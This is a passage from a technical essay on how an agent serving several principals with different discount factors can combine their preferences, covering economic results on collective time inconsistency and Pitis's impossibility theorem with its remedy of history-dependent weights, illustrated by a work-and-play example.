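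The plan the principals choose also depends on when they choose it. Suppose they agree on (0.75, 2.43), which requires two steps of play before work. After the first step, the rest of the plan is worth (0.5, 2.7), and after the second it is worth (0, 3). The state has not changed, so the front is the same at every step, but the value of the remaining plan moves along it until all of it goes to the patient principal. If the principals choose again after the first step by the same reasoning, they will pick (0.75, 2.43) again and postpone work by another step.

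A fair rule doesn't prevent this. Suppose the principals pick the point that gives each of them the same share of their best possible return. The agent then plays twice, plays with a probability of about 29% at the third step, and works from then on. Both principals get 79% of their best return, compared with 50% under the stationary policy that treats them equally. But if the agent applies the rule again at every step, it always plays, so the impatient principal gets 100% of its best return and the patient one gets nothing.

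Re-planning with a guarantee can even lead to a dominated result. To guarantee the impatient principal a value of 0.25, an agent plans to toss a coin at the first step and work afterwards. If it solves the same problem again at every step, it tosses a coin every time. The impatient principal then gets 0.5, twice the guaranteed amount, and the patient one gets 1.5 instead of the planned 2.85.

One could instead require the guarantee to hold at every step, judged from that step onwards. The stationary policy that plays with a probability of 25% meets this requirement with the smallest loss to the patient principal. To raise the impatient principal's return from some later step by a small amount e, the agent must increase the probability of play at that step by 2e, and it can then reduce the probability at the step before by e. A step's delay multiplies the patient principal's loss from play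 by 0.9, so the change adds a loss of 1.8 for every 1 that it saves. The agent should therefore never give the impatient principal a return of more than 0.25 from any step. As the table shows, the patient principal loses 0.15 if the guarantee has to hold only once and 0.75 if it has to hold at every step.

The same is true of equal shares. If the impatient principal must get a share c of the best possible return from every step, the policy that is best for the patient principal plays with probability c throughout and leaves the patient principal a share of 1 − c. The largest equal share that both can get from every step is therefore 50%. They can each get 79% only if they judge the plan from the first step and accept that one of them will later want to change it.

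## What economists found about collective discounting

Economists have studied the same conflict in households, company boards and governments. They usually ask what preferences a group could have, rather than what policy an agent should follow. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, point out that even married couples have reason to differ in patience. They cite Canadian estimates by Browning that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50% more years from then on than he can. If such a couple weights both partners' returns equally, its joint decisions show a present bias that neither partner has.

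### Why averaging produces present bias

Suppose two principals always receive the same rewards, have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and count equally. To the group, a reward of 1 at step t is worth the average of its values to the two principals:

D(t) = (0.5ᵗ + 0.9ᵗ)/2.

Dividing D(t + 1) by D(t) gives the group's discount factor for one more step of delay:

| Step t | D(t) | Impatient principal's share of D(t) | Group's factor for the next step |
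|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 50% | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 36% | 0.757 |
| 2 | 0.530 | 24% | 0.806 |
| 3 | 0.427 | 15% | 0.841 |
| 10 | 0.175 | 0.3% | 0.899 |

The group's discount factor is always an average of 0.5 and 0.9, weighted by each principal's share of D(t). The impatient principal's share starts at half and soon becomes negligible, so the factor rises from 0.70 toward 0.9.

If the group can have 10 now or 13.5 at the next step, it takes the 10, because the later reward is worth only 0.70 × 13.5 = 9.45. If both rewards are one step further away, it prefers to wait, because 10 at step 1 is worth 7.00 and 13.5 at step 2 is worth 7.16. The same reversal happens for any later reward between about 13.2 and 14.3. Neither principal ever reverses such a choice. The impatient one always prefers the 10, and the patient one always prefers to wait.

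Other weights and discount factors produce the same pattern. For two principals with weights w₁ and w₂,

D(t)D(t + 2) − D(t + 1)² = w₁w₂γ₁ᵗγ₂ᵗ(γ₁ − γ₂)².

The right side is positive whenever both principals have some weight and their factors differ, so the group's factor rises at every step. Jackson and Yariv prove this for any number of principals with the same utility function. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2016), in *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience*, extend the result to people who are already present-biased. If their discount functions differ but can be ranked by strength of bias, the average is more biased than the least biased function.

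In a large group with discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on step t is 1/(1 + t), which is hyperbolic discounting. A researcher who fitted one discount function to the group's average behaviour would find a present bias even though no member has one.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A method of combining preferences other than a weighted sum might avoid the reversal. In *The aggregation of preferences*, Zuber (2011) finds that social preferences that satisfy the Pareto condition, ignore the past and are time consistent must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, each of which is a sum over time. These social preferences can be stationary, meaning that delaying two plans equally never changes which is better, only if everyone has the same constant discount rate. In *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?* (2011), he reaches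 the same conclusion for people who live for several periods.

In Zuber's model, each person can have a separate stream of consumption, which shows why the rates must be equal. If two plans differ only in what Ada consumes, the Pareto condition requires society to rank them as Ada does, so society must discount her consumption at her rate and, for the same reason, Bertha's at Bertha's rate. If the rates differ, a fixed gain for Ada can outweigh a fixed gain for Bertha today but not when both gains come later. The same reversal occurs in the work-and-play problem, where play is worth more than work to the group at the first step and less at the second.

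This argument does not work if everyone has to share one stream, because no plan then affects Ada alone. For this case, Jackson and Yariv assume that the group has a smooth utility function over streams, prefers one stream to another whenever all members do, and has stationary preferences that do not depend on periods in which two streams are identical. They prove that the group must then use the discount factor of one of its members. If no two members with different utility functions share a discount factor, that member is a dictator, whose preferences alone determine the group's. The journal version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), concludes that every efficient, non-dictatorial way of combining utility functions is time inconsistent.

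The proof first uses a theorem by Koopmans, who showed in 1960 that preferences of this kind must discount with a single factor. It then shows that a factor belonging to no member leads the group to reject something that all its members want. For example, suppose the members have factors of 0.5 and 0.9 and the group uses 0.7. They can change a steady income by adding 48 now, subtracting 140 at the next step and adding 100 at the step after that. For someone with discount factor γ, the change is worth

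48 − 140γ + 100γ² = 100(γ − 0.6)(γ − 0.8).

This is +3 for both members and −1 for the group. The expression is negative only for discount factors between 0.6 and 0.8, a range that includes the group's factor but neither member's. If utility is proportional to income, one can construct a similar change around any factor that no member has by making the negative range narrow enough.

The theorem applies only when there are at least three periods. With only two, everyone agrees that more is better in each period, and a group that uses an average discount factor never goes against a unanimous preference. The theorem also allows different groups to have different dictators, so the same person doesn't have to decide for every possible set of members' preferences.

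Voting doesn't solve the problem either. In an example by Jackson and Yariv, three people vote on changes to a steady income. Their discount factors are 0, 0.5 and 1, which are extreme values chosen to keep the numbers simple:

| Changes at steps 0, 1 and 2 | Value with factor 0 | Value with factor 0.5 | Value with factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: no change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan B: +1, −6, +6 | +1 | −0.50 | +1 |
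| Plan C: +2, −6, +3 | +2 | −0.25 | −1 |

One majority prefers B to A, another prefers C to B, and a third majority prefers A to C. The person with the middle discount factor does not decide the outcome, since that person prefers A to B and is outvoted. Jackson and Yariv prove that with three or more voters and no limits on the possible streams, majority voting produces such cycles unless a majority share the same discount factor.

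### Choosing for other people in the laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested how people make these decisions for others. Sixty participants at the University of California, Los Angeles, each made 38 choices between two sets of payments for a group of three. After every choice, the computer paired the participants at random and assigned each a role in a group. Each participant's pay depended on what their partner had chosen for that role, so their own choices affected only someone else's earnings. They earned $39 on average, plus $5 for attending.

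Jackson and Yariv wanted to control the discount factors, so they represented three periods by blue, red and grey tokens instead of making participants wait for payments. For a group member with a discount factor of 0.9, a blue token was worth 1 cent, a red one 0.9 cents and a grey one 0.81 cents. In the main sessions, participants saw only the resulting payments. In additional sessions, they also saw the tokens and discount factors, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from those in the main sessions.

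One pair of choices involved members with factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and a third member who always received 80:

| Choice | Tokens | Payments to the three members | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, early | 105 blue | 105, 105, 80 | 290 |
| Original, late | 160 red | 32, 144, 80 | 256 |
| Delayed, early | 105 red | 21, 95, 80 | 196 |
| Delayed, late | 160 grey | 6, 130, 80 | 216 |

More than a third of the participants picked the early option in the original choice and the late one in the delayed choice, as someone who maximises the sum would. Someone who cares only about equality would pick the early option both times.

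Jackson and Yariv used three such pairs to classify 60 participants. 75% were present-biased, and only one chose consistently. Someone choosing at random would make the same original and delayed choice in all three pairs about one time in eight, so random errors alone are unlikely to explain why so few participants were consistent.

Just under a third of the participants chose as if they cared only about the total payment, and the others also disliked inequality. A rule that weighted the sum of payments by 0.75 and their standard deviation by −0.25 matched about 72% of all decisions. Allowing each participant a different weight raised this to 82%.

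The experiment is good evidence that people who balance others' interests tend to reverse their choices when all the rewards are delayed. It is weaker evidence about what they would do as time passes, because they never revisited a decision. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, propose a better test. A participant would choose between two streams of payments, the group would receive the first payment from the chosen stream, and the participant would then choose again between the remaining payments.

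### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

This criticism is part of a broader objection by Millner and Heal to the claim that groups must be time inconsistent. They build on Halevy (2015), who in *Time Consistency* separates three properties:

- **Stationarity:** at a given date, adding the same first step to two plans does not change which is better.
- **Time invariance:** the group ranks plans that start now in the same way, whatever the date.
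- **Time consistency:** as before, today's ranking of two plans with the same first step matches tomorrow's ranking of what remains of them.

Any two of these properties imply the third. For example, suppose a group is time consistent and time invariant, and it compares two plans that share a first step. Because the group is time consistent, it ranks the plans today the way it will rank their remainders tomorrow. Because it is time invariant, it will rank the remainders tomorrow the way it would rank them today if they started now. The shared first step therefore doesn't affect the ranking, so the group's preferences are stationary.

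An individual with one discount factor has all three properties, and there is no need to choose between them. A group with factors of 0.5 and 0.9 has to choose:

| Date of the decision | Options | Equal weights at every date | Weights that follow the first plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 10 at step 0 or 13.5 at step 1 | Take 10 | Take 10 |
| Step 0 | 10 at step 1 or 13.5 at step 2 | Wait | Wait |
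| Step 1 | 10 at step 1 or 13.5 at step 2 | Take 10 | Wait |

The two decisions at step 0 differ, so the group's preferences are not stationary. If the group takes the 10 at step 1, it treats an immediate reward as it did at step 0 but breaks its earlier plan. If it waits, it keeps to the plan but treats an immediate reward differently than it did at step 0.

Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency corresponds to stationarity, and they also tacitly assume time invariance. Under Halevy's definitions, their theorem rules out stationary preferences for a non-dictatorial group, but the group can still be time consistent if its preferences are not time invariant. Koopmans and two co-authors drew a similar distinction in 1964, noting that stationarity concerns only the ordering that guides present decisions.

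In these terms, an agent that re-plans with the original weights is time invariant but not time consistent.

### Weights that change with the date

To keep to its first plan, a group has to multiply each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor at every step, as in the work-and-play problem. If the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, principal i's weight after t steps is

wᵢ(t) = wᵢγᵢᵗ / (w₁γ₁ᵗ + w₂γ₂ᵗ + … + wₙγₙᵗ).

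Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum with different discount factors is time consistent only if its weights follow this rule. With equal initial weights and factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the impatient principal's weight is 50% at step 0, 36% at step 1 and 24% at step 2, the same as the shares of D(t) above.

A group can also keep the original weights and apply them to each principal's total return from step 0 onward. Past rewards are already fixed, so this leads to the same decisions as the rule for the weights. That rule therefore produces the same behaviour as a binding plan.

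Millner and Heal argue against time-invariant preferences with the example of Ada and Bertha, identical twins who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. A planner gives each of them half. Ada is impatient and spends her share quickly, while Bertha saves. If the planner returns ten years later with time-invariant preferences, she gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada so that they have equal shares again. Most people would probably find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her money.

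But under the rule, the weights depend only on the date, not on what anyone has received. In the choice between 10 at step 1 and 13.5 at step 2, neither principal receives anything at step 0, yet the impatient principal's weight falls from 50% to 36%. The impatient principal loses influence without having received anything, unlike Ada, whose past spending justifies giving her less now.

Millner and Heal accept that time invariance may better describe decisions by successive generations. In their other example, a country finds enough oil to last for many generations, and the citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract. Those citizens have no particular reason to use their grandparents' weights. Millner and Heal are describing how such decisions are likely to be made, not defending them. Their own welfare criterion for this case counts everyone's lifetime utility, including that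 of people not yet born, and is time consistent.

Some evidence suggests that households behave as if their weights changed. According to Millner and Heal, a 2014 study by Adams and three colleagues rejected the hypothesis that households discount with one shared factor and fixed weights. The study found considerable support for a model with different discount factors and weights that follow the rule above. Adams and colleagues attributed time inconsistency to differences in patience, but by Halevy's definition, households that fit this model are time consistent.

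### Private consumption and shared outcomes

The twins can divide their inheritance once, then make their own decisions and trade with each other. Suppose Bertha gives Ada 10 now in return for 15 at the next step. With discount factors of 0.5 for Ada and 0.9 for Bertha, Ada gains 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 and Bertha gains 13.5 − 10 = 3.5. Both gain because they differ in patience. If both had a factor of 0.9, Ada would lose 3.5.

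A couple deciding when to move house can't divide the outcome in this way. They have to move at the same time, so one of them must accept the date the other prefers, unless they have something else to trade. By contrast, if an agent's actions produce things that its principals can divide and exchange, the agent may only need to allocate shares and let the principals decide how to use them.

Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, studies a group whose members consume separately but save together. They pool their capital, use it to produce more goods, and divide whatever they do not invest. He finds that an efficient plan leads to the same rule for the weights as Millner and Heal's. At every step, each member's new weight is the old weight times the member's discount factor, divided by the weighted average of all the factors. That average also serves as the group's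 discount factor for the step. (Pitis uses a similar update for an agent in an MDP.)

For example, suppose the twins receive a fixed amount of goods at every step, can't save, and each have a utility equal to the logarithm of what they consume. An efficient plan then gives each twin a share equal to her current weight. With equal initial weights, Ada gets 50% at step 0, 36% at step 1 and 0.3% at step 10. Under such a plan, the impatient members of a group eventually get almost nothing, and they would then have a strong reason to renegotiate.

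### The case for a single social rate

If a government discounts everything at one rate, its preferences are stationary, time invariant and time consistent. It can evaluate a project without knowing when its policy began or whose discount rates have carried weight so far, but choosing the rate is difficult.

Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, asked more than 2,000 economists which rate governments should use for projects to limit climate change. The answers averaged about 4% per year, with a standard deviation of about 3%. He then averaged the economists' discount functions, not their rates, so the resulting rate falls from about 4% at first to about 1.2% after a century. Anchugina and colleagues describe Weitzman's related result that the rate for the very distant future approaches the lowest rate under consideration.

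A survey like this can address uncertainty as well as disagreement, but the two need different treatment as time passes. Suppose a project has an unknown survival rate per step, equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The average chance of survival to step t is then D(t), as before. Surviving the first step is evidence for the higher rate, so by Bayes' rule the probability of the lower rate falls from 50% to 36%. If the project also survives the second step, it falls to 24%. Learning therefore changes the weights exactly as time consistency requires. If two principals differ in patience, however, the passing of time provides no such evidence, and the group needs another reason to change their weights.

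*On Multiple Discount Rates* (Chambers and Echenique, 2018) examines rules for policymakers who want to consider a set of discount rates. One rule takes a weighted average of a policy's values under the different rates, and another uses the lowest value.

Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, defend a single discount rate by weakening the Pareto condition. They require the planner to follow a preference only if everyone in every generation shares it, including generations not yet born. Under this condition, a planner who gives everyone some weight generally has to be more patient than the most patient individual if the horizon is long enough.

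A simple case shows where this extra patience comes from. Suppose every generation has the discount factor γ and cares about consumption from its own period on. If the planner gives generation s a weight of αₛ, consumption in period t counts for

α₀γᵗ + α₁γᵗ⁻¹ + … + αₜ.

This equals δᵗ, the discounting of a planner with factor δ, only if the first generation's weight is 1 and every later generation's weight is δᵗ⁻¹(δ − γ). The later generations' weights are positive only if δ is larger than γ. If some people in each generation have a factor of 0.5 and others 0.9, a planner with a factor of 0.95 can give both groups positive weights of this form.

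The drawback is that the planner may overrule everyone alive. If the people alive now have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, they all prefer 10 today to 10.9 in the next period, but a planner with a factor of 0.95 values the later amount at 10.36 and waits. The next generation agrees with the planner, because it gains nothing from consumption before it is born. For an agent that serves the same two people throughout, the later generations could only be those people's future selves, and overruling both people for the sake of their future selves would be harder to justify.

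Using a single discount rate can also lower the principals' combined total. Alice and Bob's total from their hotel is highest, at 14.11, if they wait two years before expanding it. Feng and Ke's planner would be more patient than Alice and would expand it immediately, for a total of 13.00.

### Multiplying values instead of adding them

In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) find another way to keep both stationarity and the Pareto condition. They consider choices in which the principals receive a single reward at a random date, and they drop the assumption that the group maximises expected discounted utility.

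When the dates are certain, a simple version of their approach multiplies the principals' values instead of adding them. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, a reward of 10 now scores 10 × 10 = 100, and a reward of 13.5 one step later scores 6.75 × 12.15 = 82. If both rewards are delayed by one more step, the scores are 45 and 37. Each step of delay multiplies every score by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the order never changes and the group always takes the 10. If both principals prefer one option, it has the larger product.

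For random dates, Mu and colleagues use each principal's certainty equivalent, the fixed delay that the principal finds exactly as good as the random one. If a reward is equally likely to arrive now or at step 2, this delay is 0.68 steps for the impatient principal and 0.95 steps for the patient one. The group then takes a weighted average of the two. Mu and colleagues prove that a rule satisfies both the Pareto condition and stationarity if and only if it is such an average. If the group multiplies the principals' expected values, its certainty equivalent is 0.71 steps, close to the impatient principal's, because the product gives more weight to the principal with the higher discount rate.

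The group no longer values a lottery at the average of its outcomes' scores. Taking the square root of each product gives a reward of 1 a score of 1 if it arrives now and 0.45 if it arrives at step 2. A group that maximised expected discounted utility would score a lottery with an equal chance of each at 0.725, but this group scores it at 0.752.

The restriction to one reward seriously limits the method's use in reinforcement learning, where an agent usually collects many. If two plans give the same reward at the first step, adding it to each principal's return changes the plans' products by different proportions and can reverse their ranking. The method is better suited to tasks with a single reward at the end, such as delivering a parcel. Even then, an agent that learns during the task how long it is likely to take may rank the plans differently than it did at the start, as with other non-linear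 utility functions.

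## Reward that depends on history: Pitis's impossibility theorem and remedy

The theorems from economics concern streams of consumption or income. Pitis studies the same question in MDPs. He proves that when principals have ordinary reward functions but different discount factors, one ordinary reward function generally cannot represent the group's preferences, but a reward that also depends on the past can. If each principal's discount factor is constant, all the agent needs to know about the past is how many steps it has taken. It then acts like an agent that maximises the summed criterion once and keeps to the plan.

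### The axioms

Pitis's axioms apply to prospects. A prospect (s, Π) is a state s together with a policy Π for the agent to follow from there. The policy may change over time. The notation aΠ means taking action a and then following Π. Principal i has values Vᵢ and preferences ≽ᵢ, and the group has values V and preferences ≽. The sign ∼ means indifference.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
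| Expected utility | The principals and the group each rank lotteries over prospects by average value | x ≽ y exactly when E[V(x)] ≥ E[V(y)] |
| Dynamic consistency | Two plans with the same first action rank today as their remainders will rank after it | (s, aΠ) ≽ (s, aΛ) exactly when (s′, Π) ≽ (s′, Λ), where s′ is the random next state |
| Pareto indifference | If every principal is indifferent, so is the group | If x ∼ᵢ y for every i, then x ∼ y |
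| Unrestricted domain | The method works for any principals who satisfy the first two axioms | Any such ≽₁, …, ≽ₙ is allowed |
| Sensitivity | The group ignores nobody | Every weight wᵢ in the group's weighted sum differs from 0 |

The first row stands for the classic conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern. One of them, independence, requires that mixing each of two lotteries with a third, in the same proportions, never changes which is better. Together the conditions guarantee a value function that is unique except for its scale and zero point.

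The argument also assumes that preferences over prospects depend neither on the date nor on what happened earlier. Pitis calls this assumption Markov preference in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*. It means that the group has a single ranking of the plans available from a state, however and whenever the agent got there. One of his justifications is that typical reinforcement learning agents work this way. He also shows that the assumption can be made true by construction, by adding to the state whatever part of the history affects preferences, and the remedy uses the same idea.

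### One multiplier for the future

An ordinary Bellman equation multiplies the future by a constant γ. In the 2019 paper, Pitis derives a more general form from the axioms for a single decision-maker:

V(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[V(s′, Π)].

The multiplier Γ must be positive but may depend on the state and action.

To see why, fix a state s and an action a, and consider all the plans Π that could follow. The agent can value these plans before it takes a, using V(s, aΠ), or after, using the average of V(s′, Π). By dynamic consistency, both sets of values rank the plans and all lotteries over them in the same way. V(s, aΠ) must therefore equal the average of V(s′, Π) multiplied by a positive number, Γ(s, a), plus a constant, R(s, a).

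Γ can exceed 1 in some states, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. In Pitis's example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. The low path is worth 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50, and the agent can jump down a level but cannot climb back up. Pitis assigns reasonable-looking values to several routes that combine these paths. No fixed discount factor can reproduce those values, but one that varies with the state and action can.

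*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) summarises a parallel result by Bowling and colleagues. A Markov reward function can represent preferences over policies if and only if the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, under the fifth axiom, putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference between their values by a factor that depends only on that step. A patient and an impatient principal can each satisfy this axiom, but the sum of their values may not.

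### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi showed that if the principals and the group all maximise expected utility and the group satisfies Pareto indifference, the group's value must be a weighted sum:

V(x) = c + w₁V₁(x) + w₂V₂(x) + … + wₙVₙ(x).

Suppose one principal values prospects A, B and C at 1, 0 and 0.5, and the other values them at 0, 3 and 1.5. Both principals are indifferent between C and a coin toss between A and B, so the group must be indifferent too. The group maximises expected utility, so it values the coin toss, and therefore C, at the average of V(A) and V(B). The same reasoning applies to every mixture of prospects, so the group's value must be a weighted sum of the principals' values.

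Pareto indifference does not guarantee positive weights, because a group that wanted the opposite of what one principal wants would also satisfy it. Positive weights require the further condition that the group prefers whatever its members all prefer.

### The proof

Pitis combines the two results. For two principals, let Γ₁ and Γ₂ be their multipliers after some action a in state s, and let Γ be the group's. Write vᵢ(Π) for principal i's average value of following Π from the next state. If the group's value is a weighted sum both before and after the action, the generalised Bellman equation becomes

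w₁(R₁ + Γ₁v₁(Π)) + w₂(R₂ + Γ₂v₂(Π)) + c = R + Γ(w₁v₁(Π) + w₂v₂(Π) + c).

The same equation holds for any other plan Λ. Subtracting one from the other removes the rewards and constants and leaves

w₁(Γ₁ − Γ)d₁ + w₂(Γ₂ − Γ)d₂ = 0,

where dᵢ = vᵢ(Π) − vᵢ(Λ) is how much better Π is than Λ for principal i.

Because the domain is unrestricted, the principals may have preferences under which only principal 1 cares about the choice between Π and Λ. Then d₂ = 0 and d₁ ≠ 0, and since w₁ ≠ 0, Γ must equal Γ₁. Similarly, if only principal 2 cares about the choice between some other pair of plans, Γ must equal Γ₂. The group's discount factor must therefore equal every principal's, which is impossible if theirs differ.

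Any two pairs of plans give two equations, and the only solution is again Γ = Γ₁ = Γ₂ unless the differences d₁ and d₂ are in the same proportion in both pairs. In the work-and-play problem with equal weights, for example, playing once and then working is better for the group than working forever, by 3.20 to 3.00. Adding a step of play before both plans changes the difference from 0.20 to −0.02, so Γ would have to be −0.1. Playing forever is worse than working forever by 2.00, and adding a step of play before both increases the gap to 2.20, so Γ would have to be 1.1. No single Γ fits both comparisons, and a negative Γ violates dynamic consistency even on its own.

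The theorem already allows Γ to vary with the state and action, so a more flexible discount factor cannot avoid it. The group could drop an axiom instead. It would give up dynamic consistency by re-planning, or sensitivity by adopting one principal's preferences outright. The axioms of expected utility are also open to challenge. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward function can express only goals that are always comparable and that trade off against each other on a common scale. A group whose members want different things might reasonably decline to rank some pairs of plans, although an agent that has to act would still need some way to choose between them.

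### The remedy

Pitis keeps all five axioms and gives up Markov preference. The group's value is still a weighted sum at every step, but the weights may depend on the past, and dynamic consistency determines how they change.

Suppose the current weights are w₁ and w₂ and the agent is about to take action a in state s. Leaving out the averages over next states, the part of the group's value that still depends on later decisions is

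w₁Γ₁(s, a)V₁(s′, Π) + w₂Γ₂(s, a)V₂(s′, Π).

To rank plans the same way after the action, the group needs new weights in proportion to w₁Γ₁ and w₂Γ₂. In general,

wᵢ′ = wᵢ Γᵢ(s, a) / Γ(s, a),

where Γ can be any positive number that is the same for all principals. With constant factors, this is the rule that Millner and Heal found for time-consistent groups: multiply each principal's weight by that principal's own discount factor at every step. The group's immediate reward is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, with the weights that apply at that moment.

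The agent has to store one number per principal, that principal's current weight. If these weights are part of the state, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so standard methods for MDPs apply again. Pitis proves that this scheme satisfies the axioms.

Agents with a non-linear utility function need a different kind of memory, because their past rewards can affect which action is best. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) explains that the standard solution adds the accumulated rewards to the state, so the agent may have to keep observing its rewards after training. An agent that uses Pitis's weights needs only the discount factors and a record of its own states and actions to update them.

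### The remedy in the work-and-play problem

With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, each step multiplies the patient principal's weight relative to the impatient one's by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. After t steps the ratio is 1.8ᵗ. In this table, the designer chooses Γ so that the two weights always add up to 2:

| Step | Patient principal's weight relative to the impatient one's | Group's reward for play | Group's reward for work | Best action |
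|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.300 | Play |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.357 | 0.386 | Work |
| 2 | 3.24 | 0.236 | 0.458 | Work |
| 10 | 357 | 0.003 | 0.598 | Work |

The problem has only one state, so an ordinary reward function would give play the same reward at every step. Here the reward is non-Markovian because it falls from 0.500 to 0.003.

The agent plays once and then works, just as it does under the original summed criterion. After t steps with constant factors, principal i's stored weight is wᵢγᵢᵗ divided by the product of all the values of Γ so far. The group discounts its reward at step t by the same product, so the two cancel and leave wᵢγᵢᵗrᵢ, which is principal i's contribution to the summed criterion. Every policy therefore has the same value in both formulations, and an agent with stored weights makes the same choices as one that maximises the sum at the first step and never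 reconsiders.

The stored weights also depend only on the starting weights and the number of steps, so a single counter can replace them, however many principals there are. If the designer sets Γ to the largest discount factor, the remedy becomes Feinberg and Shwartz's method of adding the step number to the state. This fits Bahmani and colleagues' finding that a counter is all the memory the best policy needs. They distinguish their work from Pitis's by describing his as an analysis of several discount factors within one agent. But he also has several principals in mind, and the mathematics is the same either way.

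As Pitis notes, the axioms do not determine the group's own discount factor Γ, because it cancels. The designer could set Γ to 0.9 at every step, which keeps the patient principal's weight at 1 and shrinks the other, or to 1, which means the group does not discount and both weights shrink toward 0. The agent behaves identically either way, so nobody could infer the group's patience from its behaviour. A learning algorithm may still do better with one choice than another. With Γ = 1, for instance, late rewards become so small that estimation errors could hide the differences between actions.

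### When the past matters beyond the date

The remedy does more than a step counter would when the discount factors vary with the state or action. For example, a principal's discount factor might partly reflect the risk that they lose interest in the project, and that risk might be higher in some situations.

Suppose the agent spends one step in either a hurried or a calm state before it reaches the work-and-play state. The patient principal's discount factor is 0.9 everywhere. The impatient principal's is 0.5 in the hurried state, 0.9 in the calm state and 0.5 from then on. After the calm state, the two principals still have equal weights, so the agent plays once and then works. After the hurried state, the patient principal's weight is already 1.8 times the impatient principal's, so the agent works from the start. The agent reaches the same state after the same number of steps in both cases,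 so adding a step counter to the state would not distinguish them.

The stored weights can be a compact summary of the past. If the agent passes through 20 such states, each hurried or calm, there are more than a million possible histories. But the ratio depends only on how many of the states were hurried, so it has 21 possible values. In other problems, the factors may combine in so many ways that nearly every history gives a different ratio.

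### The first step's hold on later ones

The starting weights and discount factors fully determine the agent's later weights, so the remedy is open to the same objection as any binding plan, an objection Pitis discusses as first-period dictatorship. With constant discount factors, the patient principal also comes to dominate. In the work-and-play problem, the impatient principal would need a starting weight more than 214 times the patient principal's to get a single step of play at step 10.

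Storing the weights in the state does not answer this objection. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes a similar point about people whose preferences change. A designer can include a person's current preferences in the state, but must still decide whether to judge each action by the person's preferences at that moment or at some other time. Similarly, an agent can track its principals' weights perfectly even if there is no good reason for those weights to start at the first step.

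Pitis considers two ways to limit the influence of the past. Under N-step commitment, a plan binds the agent for only N steps. The effect depends on how the agent renews its plan. In the work-and-play problem, an agent that makes a new plan every N steps plays once at the start of each plan, then works until the next. By the first step's criterion, this is worth 2.09 if N is 2, 2.78 if N is 5 and 3.04 if N is 10.

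The agent could instead fix each action N steps in advance. N = 1 is then enough for the full 3.20, because the agent always decides about the next step, for which it prefers work by 0.27 to 0.25, and cannot reconsider when that step arrives. But if the impatient principal's weight is 2, the agent plays forever unless N is at least 3.

Historical discounting lets the influence of earlier preferences fade. A simple version adds up the summed criteria of all steps so far, multiplying a criterion that is k steps old by ηᵏ. If η is 0, only the current criterion counts and the agent re-plans at every step. If η is 0.9, the patient principal's relative weight rises from 1 and levels off at about 2.9, so the impatient principal never becomes negligible. The agent then plays for three steps before starting work, a plan worth 3.06 by the first step's criterion. If η is 2/3 or less, the agent plays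 forever.

Pitis illustrates his proposals with a table of values for the work-and-play problem. The values range from 2.635 to 3.200, and playing once and then working has the highest. How much the group loses by loosening its commitment therefore depends on the details, and the loss can be small.

Both proposals give up some dynamic consistency. Given the other axioms, dynamic consistency requires each principal's weight to change by that principal's discount factor, so an agent that uses any other weights will abandon its earlier plans in some problems.

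### Weights that follow beliefs

Principals' weights can also shift because the principals disagree about facts. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes of each policy. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) drop this assumption in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and find that a Pareto optimal agent must give more weight over time to the principal whose beliefs better predict what the agent observes.

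In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting the cake.

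*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, proves that no fixed weights can produce this policy. The robot gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's share of the total weight is below 1/3, gives Alice the whole cake if her share is above 2/3, and splits the cake if her share is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, but however the robot breaks the tie, either Alice or Bob expects less than 27.

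The solution is to multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal assigned to the observations so far, given the agent's actions. If the weights start equal and the cake looks red, Alice's share becomes 90% and she gets the cake. Desai and colleagues derive this rule from a single imaginary problem in which a hidden coin toss at the start, with probabilities equal to the weights, determines whose beliefs and utility function are correct. The best policy for this problem is Pareto optimal for the two principals, and the weights change by Bayes' rule as the agent learns about the coin toss.

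Desai and colleagues also tested the rule in a small grid world. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach one goal and believed that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wanted it to reach another and believed that moves fail 20% of the time. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for principal 2's goal, then turned toward principal 1's after eight successful moves. Each success multiplies principal 1's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight of them multiply it by about 6. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. Principal 1 had thought this impossible, so principal 1's weight fell to zero.

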